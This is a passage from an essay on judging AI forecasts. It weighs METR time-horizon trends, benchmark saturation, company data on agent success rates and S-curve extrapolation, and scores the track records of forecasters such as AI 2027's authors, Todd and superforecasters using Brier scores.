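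Other sceptics are waiting for experts to agree, rather than for the capability to come closer. Karnofsky, in *AI Timelines*, sympathises with people who first want to hear from a mature field of researchers, like the one that studies climate change. But he notes that no such field exists for this question, and that AI might arrive before one does. He also doesn't see how a true idea could ever gain expert consensus if everyone ignored ideas that lacked it.

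Newport's standard also requires him to keep checking how close the capability is. When he wrote, he thought the best coding models struggled to produce anything beyond simple demonstrations. In 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had in 2021–2025. The figure is the company's own, and more code doesn't necessarily mean better research. But it bears on the ability Newport said was missing, so someone who accepted his argument when he made it can't simply repeat it now. His rule also works only if the warning comes early enough. If safeguards take ten years to build and nobody can tell that the danger is coming until five years before it arrives, people who wait to be convinced will start building too late.

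## Weighing recent AI progress as evidence

Progress in AI raises the probability of a forecast only if that progress was more likely under the forecast than under its rivals. Suppose a forecaster who expects AI to take over AI research by 2030 gave a 90% chance that AI systems would complete day-long programming tasks by the end of 2026, while a sceptic who expected progress to stall gave 10%. If the systems succeed, the odds of the forecaster's view against the sceptic's rise ninefold. But suppose another sceptic also gave 90%, because she expected AI to become excellent at programming but remain poor at deciding what to research. The success is then no reason to prefer the forecaster's view to hers.

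The same news can therefore justify a large change of mind in one person and almost none in another. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reported that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Zvi had expected this and changed his estimates only slightly in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a much smaller effect, so he had more to learn from it.

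Results that arrive together also overlap as evidence. If a new model does well on ten tests, the reader mostly learns that it is better than the last one. Someone who treats the tests as independent and triples the odds of rapid AI change for each one would multiply those odds by an absurd 59,049.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR publishes the chart that people cite most often as evidence of rapid progress. It plots each AI system's *time horizon*, which is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the system can complete at a stated success rate. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that such a measure was needed because AI systems master most tests within a few years, and nobody can compare a score on an old test with a score on its harder replacement. Measuring tasks by human working time puts easy and hard ones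 on the same scale.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR assembles more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each one is self-contained, and a program can check the result.
2. It pays skilled people, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has to rely on estimates.
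3. It runs each AI system on every task several times. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* gives about eight runs per task for the original study, and METR now does six.
4. It fits a curve that relates the system's chance of success to the time people needed.

The curve has this form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and b measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. The 80% horizon is the task length at which (t/h)^b equals one quarter. The 80% horizon is therefore a quarter of the 50% horizon if b is 1, and a sixteenth if b is one half.

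A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and the AI usually finishes several times faster. Its chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so it isn't 50% on every two-hour task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and gave mixed results on the rest.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
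|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | released 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | released March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | released December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | released August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | released February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | added to the chart May 2026 | about 16 hours or more |
| GPT-6 Astra | reported November 2026 | about a working week |

The figures down to Opus 4.6 come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). The last row is based on METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) takes the figure from the news site The Information.

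### Noise, bias and tidy tasks

The recent values are very uncertain. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection and few were left that could show its upper limit. Lee quotes METR's David Rein as writing, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. The November update added much longer tasks, which should help, though people's times on them are partly estimates.

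METR also thinks its human times are probably too long. The people it pays don't know the project behind each task, so a "two-hour task" would take a new hire or freelancer two hours, and an experienced employee might finish it much faster. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, goes further, arguing that we can learn almost nothing of substance from the chart, partly because METR timed a small and biased sample of people. His objection is strong against any particular value but weaker against the trend. If people took three times too long on every task, every horizon would be three times too high, but the doubling time would stay the same. To show that the trend is distorted, Witkin would need to show that the error grows with the length of the task. It might, since lack of context could matter more in a week's work than in ten minutes' work.

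The tasks are also tidier than most work. They involve no other people or competing programs, few limit what the system can spend, and few carry severe penalties for mistakes. METR found that the AI agents it tested did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when it was checked automatically. For example, a software patch can pass every test but have other problems that would lead any maintainer to reject it.

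METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined areas outside programming, such as self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, and found similar exponential trends but very different time horizons. METR expects horizons across all valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude, so forecasters can't apply the figure for programmers to lawyers or plumbers.

The November update included tasks that require judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked AI systems to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The systems were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results matter more for a forecast about automated research than another doubling on programming tasks would, because much of a researcher's work is choosing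 good experiments.

### From sixteen hours to a working year

People who extend the chart have several doubling times to choose from. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks and found doubling times of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The latest figure is about 110 days.

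These figures differ mainly in where the trend line starts. A recent start captures any real acceleration but leaves fewer models to fit, so one lucky result can change the slope. The 89-day figure also predates METR's March 2026 correction of a mistake in its curve fitting. The seven-month figure covers more years, but in some of them systems could barely write a paragraph. Four months is a sensible central estimate, with 89 days and seven months as the fast and slow cases.

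A working year is about 2,000 hours, and reaching that from 16 hours takes almost exactly seven doublings. The 80% horizon starts lower, at four hours for Mythos Preview according to Ramez Naam, so it needs nine doublings.

| Starting point | Doublings | At 89 days each | At four months each | At seven months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours, at 50% success | 7.0 | 1.7 years | 2.3 years | 4.1 years |
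| 4 hours, at 80% success | 9.0 | 2.2 years | 3.0 years | 5.2 years |

Counting from May 2026, the first row gives dates from early 2028 to mid-2030. The November figures give a similar date, mid-2028. Going from a 40-hour week to a working year takes 5.6 doublings, or 1.7 years at 3.6 months per doubling.

Requiring 80% success instead of 50% adds only six to fourteen months here, but the gap between the two horizons varies a lot between models. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for that model and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. The gap is more than three doublings, or over a year at four months per doubling. Early readings at 80% can also mislead. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, reported that GPT-5 had managed only 25 minutes, and a commenter called this strong evidence against *AI 2027*,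 whose curve reached four hours by the end of 2025. Mythos Preview reached four hours in early 2026, months later than the curve predicted.

Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar, that a chart built on it doesn't show whether a system is reliable, and that there are no data at 95% or 99%. METR answers that reliable figures at 99% would require many more tasks, and it expects a similar trend there because the trends at 50% and 80% are so alike. That is a reasonable guess, but the level at 99% could be far lower. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored highest in a November test of everyday office and household tasks, but succeeded in three out of three identical runs on fewer than half of them.

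An AI that reached the 2,000-hour mark would succeed half the time at well-specified software projects that would take an outsider a year. This doesn't mean it could replace an employee for a year, but it would still be extraordinary and would probably be enough to change how laboratories do research. METR would struggle to confirm that an AI had reached this mark, because timing people on year-long tasks takes years and is very expensive.

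### A test that ran out of problems

Epoch AI's FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems that take experts hours or days. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, reported that the best systems solved about 10% of it at the start of 2025 and about 25% by the end. The hardest level, Tier 4, came out in July 2025, when the best system solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra solved 42 of the 43 problems in a corrected version, and it later solved the last one, which no AI had solved before. Epoch AI then declared the level saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The two Tier 4 scores are not perfectly comparable, because Epoch AI had found many faulty problems in between, but corrections can't explain a rise from 5% to nearly 100%.

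A low starting score on a new test is weak evidence of anything. People who write hard tests throw out problems that current systems can solve, so scores start near zero almost by design and can only rise. The speed of the rise is more informative. Someone who thought in 2025 that research-level mathematics would remain beyond AI systems for a decade was wrong within fourteen months, and has reason to recheck the other predictions they based on that view.

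A saturated test can't measure how far a system's ability exceeds it, or show whether the skill carries over to other work. According to Second Thoughts, language models had beaten people on a reading comprehension test by 2018 but were still useless for most tasks. Some systems may also have seen test questions in training, which Sarma and colleagues say has happened with widely used tests. They add that leading tests often saturate within two years, so each new case is less surprising than the last.

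Unsolved problems avoid some of these faults, because nobody can have leaked the answer. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes a large release of mathematics by an unreleased OpenAI model in October. It also reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day, after finding a wrong sign, and revised fourteen others. In late November, Zvi's *AI #196* reported that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, in a form that a computer can check. Mathematicians would still need to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. If they do, sceptics can no longer argue that AI only recombines known answers.

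Mathematics is also where an AI can most easily learn from its mistakes, because a program can check its answers. Bengio and his co-authors note that most of the striking gains since early 2025 came in areas with easily verified answers. Scores are much lower in other areas. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* describes GDPx, a November test by the research firm SemiAnalysis that puts AI systems into simulated workplaces. In one task, a system must search about 2,000 files to work on the purchase of a snack company. The best model completed 12% of the work overall, and nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. The FrontierMath results show that a low first score is a poor reason to expect a low score in two years, but the GDPx results are good evidence that AI systems cannot yet do these jobs unaided.

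### Naam's figures from inside OpenAI and Google

Naam, who calculated that the feedback from AI research is too weak to cause runaway progress, argues more directly against the charts in a later essay, *The Real World vs the Graphs*. He uses figures that OpenAI and Google have published on how often AI agents succeed at real tasks inside the two companies. He finds that agents reach 80% success on tasks that would take a person about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools.

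Naam compares these horizons with what METR's chart would predict. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many test results into a single score, and a gain of five points has roughly gone with one doubling of the 80% horizon. This rule predicts a horizon of about nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times longer than the actual one, and about six hours for Google, 41 times longer. The original *AI 2027* scenario's forecast was too high by a factor of more than 100. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than either the chart or the scenario implied.

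This is some of the best evidence available, because it comes from the work that the forecasts are about. It also answers the question in Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* (2025) of why people were still writing their own emails if AI could do hour-long tasks. But familiarity with the project explains much of the gap. METR estimated that an expert who knows a project may be up to ten times faster than the outsiders it timed. A tenfold difference would leave a three- or fourfold gap for the messiness of real work to explain. Naam also acknowledges that *AI 2027* predicted a large difference between tests and real work.

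The growth rate of the time horizon matters more than its level, because a gap of constant size would only delay the forecasts, while a widening gap would be much more damaging to them. Even a 33-fold gap is five doublings, or 20 months at four months each. An 80% horizon of 2,000 hours is almost 13 doublings from Naam's 16 minutes, which would take between 3.1 and 7.5 years at the rates in the table.

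OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration* (2026), allows a rough check. It estimates that agents' unassisted success between March and October rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If success falls with task length along METR's curve, and we use the midpoint of each range, the 50% horizon rose from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, a doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16, about a third of a doubling in seven months.

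Both results come from the same four percentages. They differ because agents improved a lot on long tasks but, if the curve is right, hardly at all on short ones, where they were already doing fairly well. The 80% figures are shaky because they extend the curve to tasks far shorter than two hours, but they agree with Naam's results, which used the companies' fuller data. An optimist can cite the first trend and a sceptic the second without misreading the data.

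Which success rate matters depends on how people use the agents. An agent that succeeds half the time at a four-hour task saves a lot of work if a researcher can quickly check the result. Without checking, errors accumulate, and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* mentions apparently finished work that people had to correct heavily. Forecasts in which AI runs research with little supervision therefore depend on the higher success rates, where progress looks slowest.

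OpenAI warns that the mix of tasks in its data changed. The figures understate progress if researchers gave agents harder work as the agents improved, and overstate it if researchers learned to give them the jobs they do well. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users, so a shift toward monitoring could raise the average even if the agents didn't improve.

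### Activity and output

Some of the steepest curves in the debate measure how much people use AI, which is easy to mistake for what they achieve with it. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that the average running time of agents at OpenAI rose elevenfold, from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher. That rise accompanied a much smaller increase in the pace of progress. According to the same article, OpenAI's frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's own version of the Epoch index, about 17% faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI estimates for the field since late 2024.

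That comparison slightly understates the agents' contribution, since models released by October owe most of their abilities to work done before the agents were used so heavily. But in an earlier report, from September, OpenAI expected overall progress to lag behind its counts of code and experiments because AI research has many potential bottlenecks. METR's estimate for Anthropic is higher, at roughly twice the earlier pace on well-defined tasks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

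Software development outside the laboratories shows a similar gap. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Writing code was evidently not the only limit on releases. A developer who writes a program faster still has to decide what it should do, test it and find people who want it.

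METR has tried to measure research output directly. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an experiment with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had cut the time from 45 minutes to under two. METR gave six AI models the best existing version and up to $10,000 per run to improve it. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no improvements that survived checking. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 produced real gains of about 1% and 1.5%, which would have cost roughly $2,500 to $3,750 in human labour by METR's very uncertain estimate. Those gains are small, though the best version was already hard to improve. Because the older models had contributed nothing, the next result should matter more for forecasts than this one.

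### Why an S-curve looks exponential at first

All the extrapolations above assume that a trend will continue. A quantity on an S-curve also grows exponentially at first, then slows as it approaches a ceiling. In the simplest version:

growth rate = starting rate × (1 − current level / ceiling)

At 10% of the ceiling, the growth rate is still 90% of its starting value, so a doubling time of four months has lengthened only to about four and a half. The table shows a horizon that starts at one minute and grows in three ways. Each row gives the horizon's length in all three cases when the exponential has doubled the listed number of times.

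| Doublings | Exponential | Ceiling of 1,000 minutes | Ceiling of 10,000 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 32 |
| 7 | 128 | 114 | 126 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 929 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 804 | 2,906 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 | 7,662 |

After seven doublings, nobody could tell the columns apart in real data. Even after ten, when the lower S-curve has fallen to half the exponential, METR's interval of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6 would be wide enough to include both. METR says it doesn't fit an S-curve to its chart partly because, with no slowdown in the data, tiny changes in the measurements would move the estimated ceiling enormously. But new results do rule out low ceilings. A horizon of a working week, or 2,400 minutes, is incompatible with the 1,000-minute ceiling but not with the 10,000-minute one.

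Theodore Modis's forecast that internet use would level off at about 72% shows how hard it is to predict where a ceiling will be. He was right to expect a limit, since no more than 100% of people can go online, but his figure was too low for the United States. AI time horizons have no such natural limit, so a sceptic who says AI is about to level off is making a harder prediction than Modis did.

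AI offers some support for Kurzweil's view that a new technology takes over when an old one slows down. Bengio and colleagues point out that the gains of 2025 came largely from training models to reason, without larger training runs. The Indian Express's *How do you measure an AI boom?* notes that Moore's law, the regular doubling of components on a chip, held for more than 50 years. But these are successes that people remember, and some extrapolations have failed. Fisher and Severini describe how the historian Henry Adams extended the growth in coal extraction into a general law of acceleration and in 1909 expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

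Laplace's rule gives a crude estimate of how long the METR trend might last. If a trend has held for seven years and nothing else is known about it, the rule puts the chance of two more years at 80%, four more at 67% and ten more at 44%. The extrapolation to a working year needs the trend to last about two to five more years, so it is more likely than not to hold, but far from certain. Laboratories have also kept the trend going by spending more each year, which they can't do indefinitely.

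### How large the likelihood ratio should be

How much a forecaster should update on recent progress depends on which sceptical view the forecast is compared with. Take a prior of 4% for AGI by 2036, close to the weighted average in the earlier example. Suppose that if AGI is coming by then, there was a 90% chance of progress on tests as fast as that of the last two years. If it isn't, suppose two explanations were equally likely beforehand. In the first, current methods stall early, and progress this fast had a 5% chance. In the second, AI masters tasks with checkable answers but lacks the judgment and reliability for other tasks, and progress this fast had a 50% chance.

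If AGI does not arrive by 2036, the chance of the observed progress was 27.5%, the average of 5% and 50%. The likelihood ratio is therefore 90 to 27.5, or about 3.3, which raises the probability of AGI by 2036 from 4% to about 12%. Among the cases without AGI, the share in which methods stall early falls from a half to one in eleven. A sceptic who expected an early stall should give up most of that belief, while one who always expected good test scores and poor judgment hardly needs to change her view.

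A tenfold longer time horizon on the same kind of programming task would now do little to change her view, but it would change considerably if an AI designed a test for AI systems that METR's staff wanted to use.

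## Judging the forecasters: records, expertise and incentives

Readers who can't assess AI progress themselves have to rely partly on other people's judgment, and the best guide to that judgment is how earlier forecasts turned out. For example, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, top human and AI forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year. Each of these famous mathematical problems carries a million-dollar prize. In September an AI system apparently solved one, though fully checking the proof could take years.

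### Brier scores

The *Brier score* measures how far a forecast was from what happened:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

A forecast's score is the squared difference between its probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. If the September proof is correct, the 5% forecast scores (0.05 − 1)², or 0.90, while a 40% forecast would have scored 0.36. If no AI had solved a Millennium Problem in 2026, the scores would have been 0.0025 and 0.16. Someone who says 50% about everything always scores 0.25.

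One bad score proves little, because events with a 5% chance should happen about once in twenty times. Forecasters are well *calibrated* if their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Someone who makes twenty forecasts of 5% and sees one of the events happen is perfectly calibrated, and averages 0.0475 despite the single score of 0.90. The Brier score also rewards honesty. If the true chance of an event is p and a forecaster says q, the expected score is:

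(q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second part is the same whatever the forecaster says, and the first part is zero only when q equals p. Forecasters therefore can't expect to improve their scores by exaggerating or hedging.

Deadlines can still make a good forecaster look bad. *2025 in AI predictions* records that Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Problem in 2025. None did, so he scored 0.36 (lower is better), while someone who had said 1% would have scored almost zero. If both had also forecast whether any AI would solve one by the end of 2026, McLau might have said 90% and the other person 2%. If the September proof is correct, McLau's average over the two questions would then be 0.19 and the other person's 0.48, so a reader who stopped scoring at the end of 2025 would have trusted the wrong forecaster.

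### Forecasts that were too early

Obsolete's *In Defense of “Artificial Intelligence”* quotes the funding proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, whose organisers hoped that ten people working for two months could make "a significant advance" in areas such as language, creativity and self-improving machines. According to Prospect, some of the field's early researchers thought machines would have human-like powers of thought within a couple of decades, and they considered chess a good sign of human-like intelligence. A computer did not beat the world chess champion until 1997, and it won through a great deal of calculation, without anything resembling general intelligence. These researchers were therefore wrong about what chess would show as well as about the dates.

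Other forecasters have missed by a wide margin too. Under Henry Adams's law of acceleration, technological progress would become vertical by 2025. Vernor Vinge wrote in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, or by 2023, though he gave 2030 as his outer limit. None of these forecasters stated a probability, so nobody can calculate their Brier scores, but a long run of confident forecasts that all fail in the same direction is evidence of bias. The optimism of 1956 to 1973 is the clearest case, though Karnofsky notes that people often exaggerate it.

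Recent predictions by prominent people have done poorly as well. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five of the eleven it tracks and counted one as correct, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The four misses were:

- Geoffrey Hinton's forecast that AI would make radiologists obsolete
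- a forecast by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI would write 90% of code
- Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025
- a forecast by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

The site chooses the "loudest" predictions, which are probably bolder than most, and five cases is a small sample. It also counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a complete miss. That is fair to anyone who acted on the date, but it scores the forecaster the same as someone who was wrong by fifty years.

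### Forecasts that were too late

People who forecast test scores have mostly made the opposite mistake. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 experts and superforecasters about threats to humanity and about several near-term measures of progress. Superforecasters are people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI systems went on to achieve:

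| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the mathematics olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average Brier score, treating each as a yes-or-no question | 0.58 | 0.82 |

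The experts did better on all four outcomes, but it is less clear how much more a reader should trust them. If the outcomes were independent, the experts' forecasts imply a chance of about 1 in 500 that all four would happen, and the superforecasters' imply about 1 in 32,000, which favours the experts by a ratio of about 65. But all four depend on the same general progress in language models. If they count as a single surprise, the ratio is closer to 2.5, which is the experts' average probability divided by the superforecasters'.

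The experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate when the institute scored all 38 resolved questions, which also covered subjects such as weapons and energy. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, especially the experts. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Expecting fast progress made forecasts more accurate in AI but less accurate in energy, so the AI results alone don't show that the experts were better forecasters. Individuals in both groups also failed to beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend.

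Other evidence suggests that the superforecasters' errors about AI were more than bad luck. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment in which the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023. Superforecasters underestimated progress the most. Machine learning researchers were better calibrated by the second year, but the superforecasters kept underestimating progress.

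Not every group underestimated the pace of progress. In a large 2016 survey, AI researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, and Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged them "just right" overall. People who forecast 2025's results shortly beforehand also did fairly well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a median forecast of 40% on FrontierMath, where the best score was 40.7%. The median forecasts were too low for a test of using ordinary computer programs (60%, against an actual 72.6%) and a test of hacking (62%, against 82%).

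Astral Codex Ten describes two explanations for the repeated underestimates. One is that AI abilities all improve together, so the misses since 2022 count as one miss, and forecasters' luck may even out later. The other is that good forecasters usually start from a base rate and adjust it slightly, which works badly in a field where a few big ideas, such as the steady gains from more computation, have predicted events better. Steinhardt's second year is only weak evidence for the base-rate explanation, because it belonged to the same run of fast progress. For test scores a year or two ahead, the recent trend is probably a better guide than a panel that expects a slowdown without giving a specific reason.

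### Todd's scoring of the last eighteen months

The widest recent comparison is Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). In a March 2025 article, Todd had argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing company hype. In October 2026 he checked that article against what had happened, along with numerical forecasts that he, AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public had made for a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute.

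| Measure | Todd's forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% by end of 2026 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 6 hours by end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 12% by 2027 | 5.7% at end of 2025 |
| Annualised revenue of leading AI companies | $225 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic by July 2026 |

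Todd underestimated progress on the first two and was within his stated range on the others, though he thinks his revenue forecast may prove too high. Most other forecasters expected even slower progress. They expected AI to reach a three-hour time horizon only by the end of 2026, and superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in revenue by then. The biggest miss was in mathematics, where more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a problem as hard as a Millennium Problem. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

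He ranks superforecasters and the public as the least accurate, and AI experts as somewhat better, though they still underestimated the pace of progress. He says company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, and that anyone who had expected their six-month predictions to come true in six to eighteen months would have done "pretty well".

This is good evidence that forecasters underestimated progress on tests, but weak evidence about which forecasters to trust next. Todd graded himself, and only five of his own forecasts were formal. If his ranges were meant to contain the answer 80% of the time, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would still have a 26% chance of missing at least two of the five. Progress was also fast during this period, which favours anyone who habitually expects fast progress, and the same people could look just as bad after eighteen slow months.

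His rule for company leaders is also generous, since a six-month prediction that takes eighteen months has taken three times as long as promised. The rule fits some of their claims better than others, because a leader may know when the next model will be ready and still be badly wrong about broader forecasts. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*, for example, quotes Amodei as expecting systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027.

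### *AI 2027* graded by its authors

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario by estimating how fast each measure moved compared with the forecast. Taken together, the measures moved at about 65% of the predicted pace.

The accuracy of individual predictions varied widely. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. The authors have since lowered their estimate of how much AI was speeding up research at the time of publication. Most of their descriptive predictions were on schedule, though some were easy or vague, such as the prediction that AI agents would be impressive but unreliable.

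At 65% of the pace, everything in the scenario takes about one and a half times as long. The rise from fully automated coding to superintelligence, which the scenario placed in 2027, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The forecasters moved this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected growth in computation and staff to slow.

The grade depends on choices the authors made after seeing the results. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75% instead of 65%, but nearly half of the predictions were about computation, so they averaged by category. Progress on the time horizon was 66% of the predicted pace on the graph they originally published and 104% on a corrected version. To their credit, they disclosed the error and chose the lower overall figure. Their method also measures only speed. If AI did well on tests but never took over research, this kind of grade could stay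 near 65% for years.

The project's forecasts have since moved in both directions. They moved later during 2025, and Todd cites Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* for a pace of 70–90% by August 2026. By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) thought in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up research five months ahead of the scenario. These revisions count against the charge of blind faith, but frequent changes also make a group's forecasts harder to score, so readers should keep each dated version and grade it separately.

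Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, which predicted AGI by 2027, has a similarly mixed record. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) counts three of the essay's eight major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong and four as unsettled. The prediction it counts as wrong was that openly available models would fall far behind.

### From test scores to society

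Forecasters who were right about what AI can do have often been wrong about its effects. Hinton's forecast about radiologists is the best-known example, and Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) quotes his own explanation of what went wrong. In 2016 he expected computers to read scans better than people within five years. He now says that about a hundred AI systems for reading scans have federal approval, but cheaper readings led hospitals to do more scans, so they still needed radiologists. He had also misunderstood the job, because his idea of a radiologist came from a former student who disliked people and only interpreted scans.

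An analysis published by Open Philanthropy found the same split in a forecasting tournament with cash prizes. Participants underestimated progress on AI tests but overestimated growth in computation and research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic effects. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania argues that people who predicted rapid improvement "have clearly been correct", and that this makes it more puzzling that growth and employment have changed so little. Todd, like most forecasters, had expected the economy to look much the same by now.

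The same person's forecasts are therefore not all equally reliable. Someone's accuracy in forecasting FrontierMath scores is useful for judging their next forecast of a test score. It is less useful for judging their forecast of when AI will run research projects, because real work is messier than tests, as Naam found in data from OpenAI and Google. It helps very little with their forecasts about hospitals or courts, which require knowledge of budgets, laws and what the staff do all day.

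The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether people who forecast the near future accurately also have better long-range views. It divided its 2022 participants into four groups by short-range accuracy, compared their estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100, and found almost no relationship between accuracy and those estimates. Superforecasters' general record therefore lends little support to their doubts about catastrophe, and their errors in forecasting AI test results don't refute those doubts.

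Their record also covers much shorter periods. A 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers found that superforecasters could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Nobody has shown that this skill extends to 2050. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, warn that tournaments are poorly suited to long-range questions, because feedback arrives slowly and short-range questions are poor substitutes. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) adds that tournament questions have clear boundaries that real problems lack.

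### Who counts as an expert

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported the 2016 survey, discusses why anyone should trust AI researchers to predict AI. In politics, a long study found that experts predicted less accurately than crude extrapolations. The paper argues that long-term progress in many technologies is regular even though breakthroughs are unpredictable, and that averaging many opinions removes some individual errors.

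Averaging can't remove an error that the respondents share, or one that comes from how they were chosen. These surveys usually invite people who have published at leading AI conferences, who know a lot about current methods but may know little about economics or the history of technology. People who think AI is a dead end are also less likely to make a career in it. Then only some of those invited reply. Suppose 200 of 1,000 invited researchers expect AGI within ten years, and half of them answer because they find the subject urgent. If only a fifth of the other 800 answer, 100 of the 260 respondents, or 38%, will expect AGI within ten years, when the true share is 20%. If the other researchers were keener to reply, the survey would understate the share instead.

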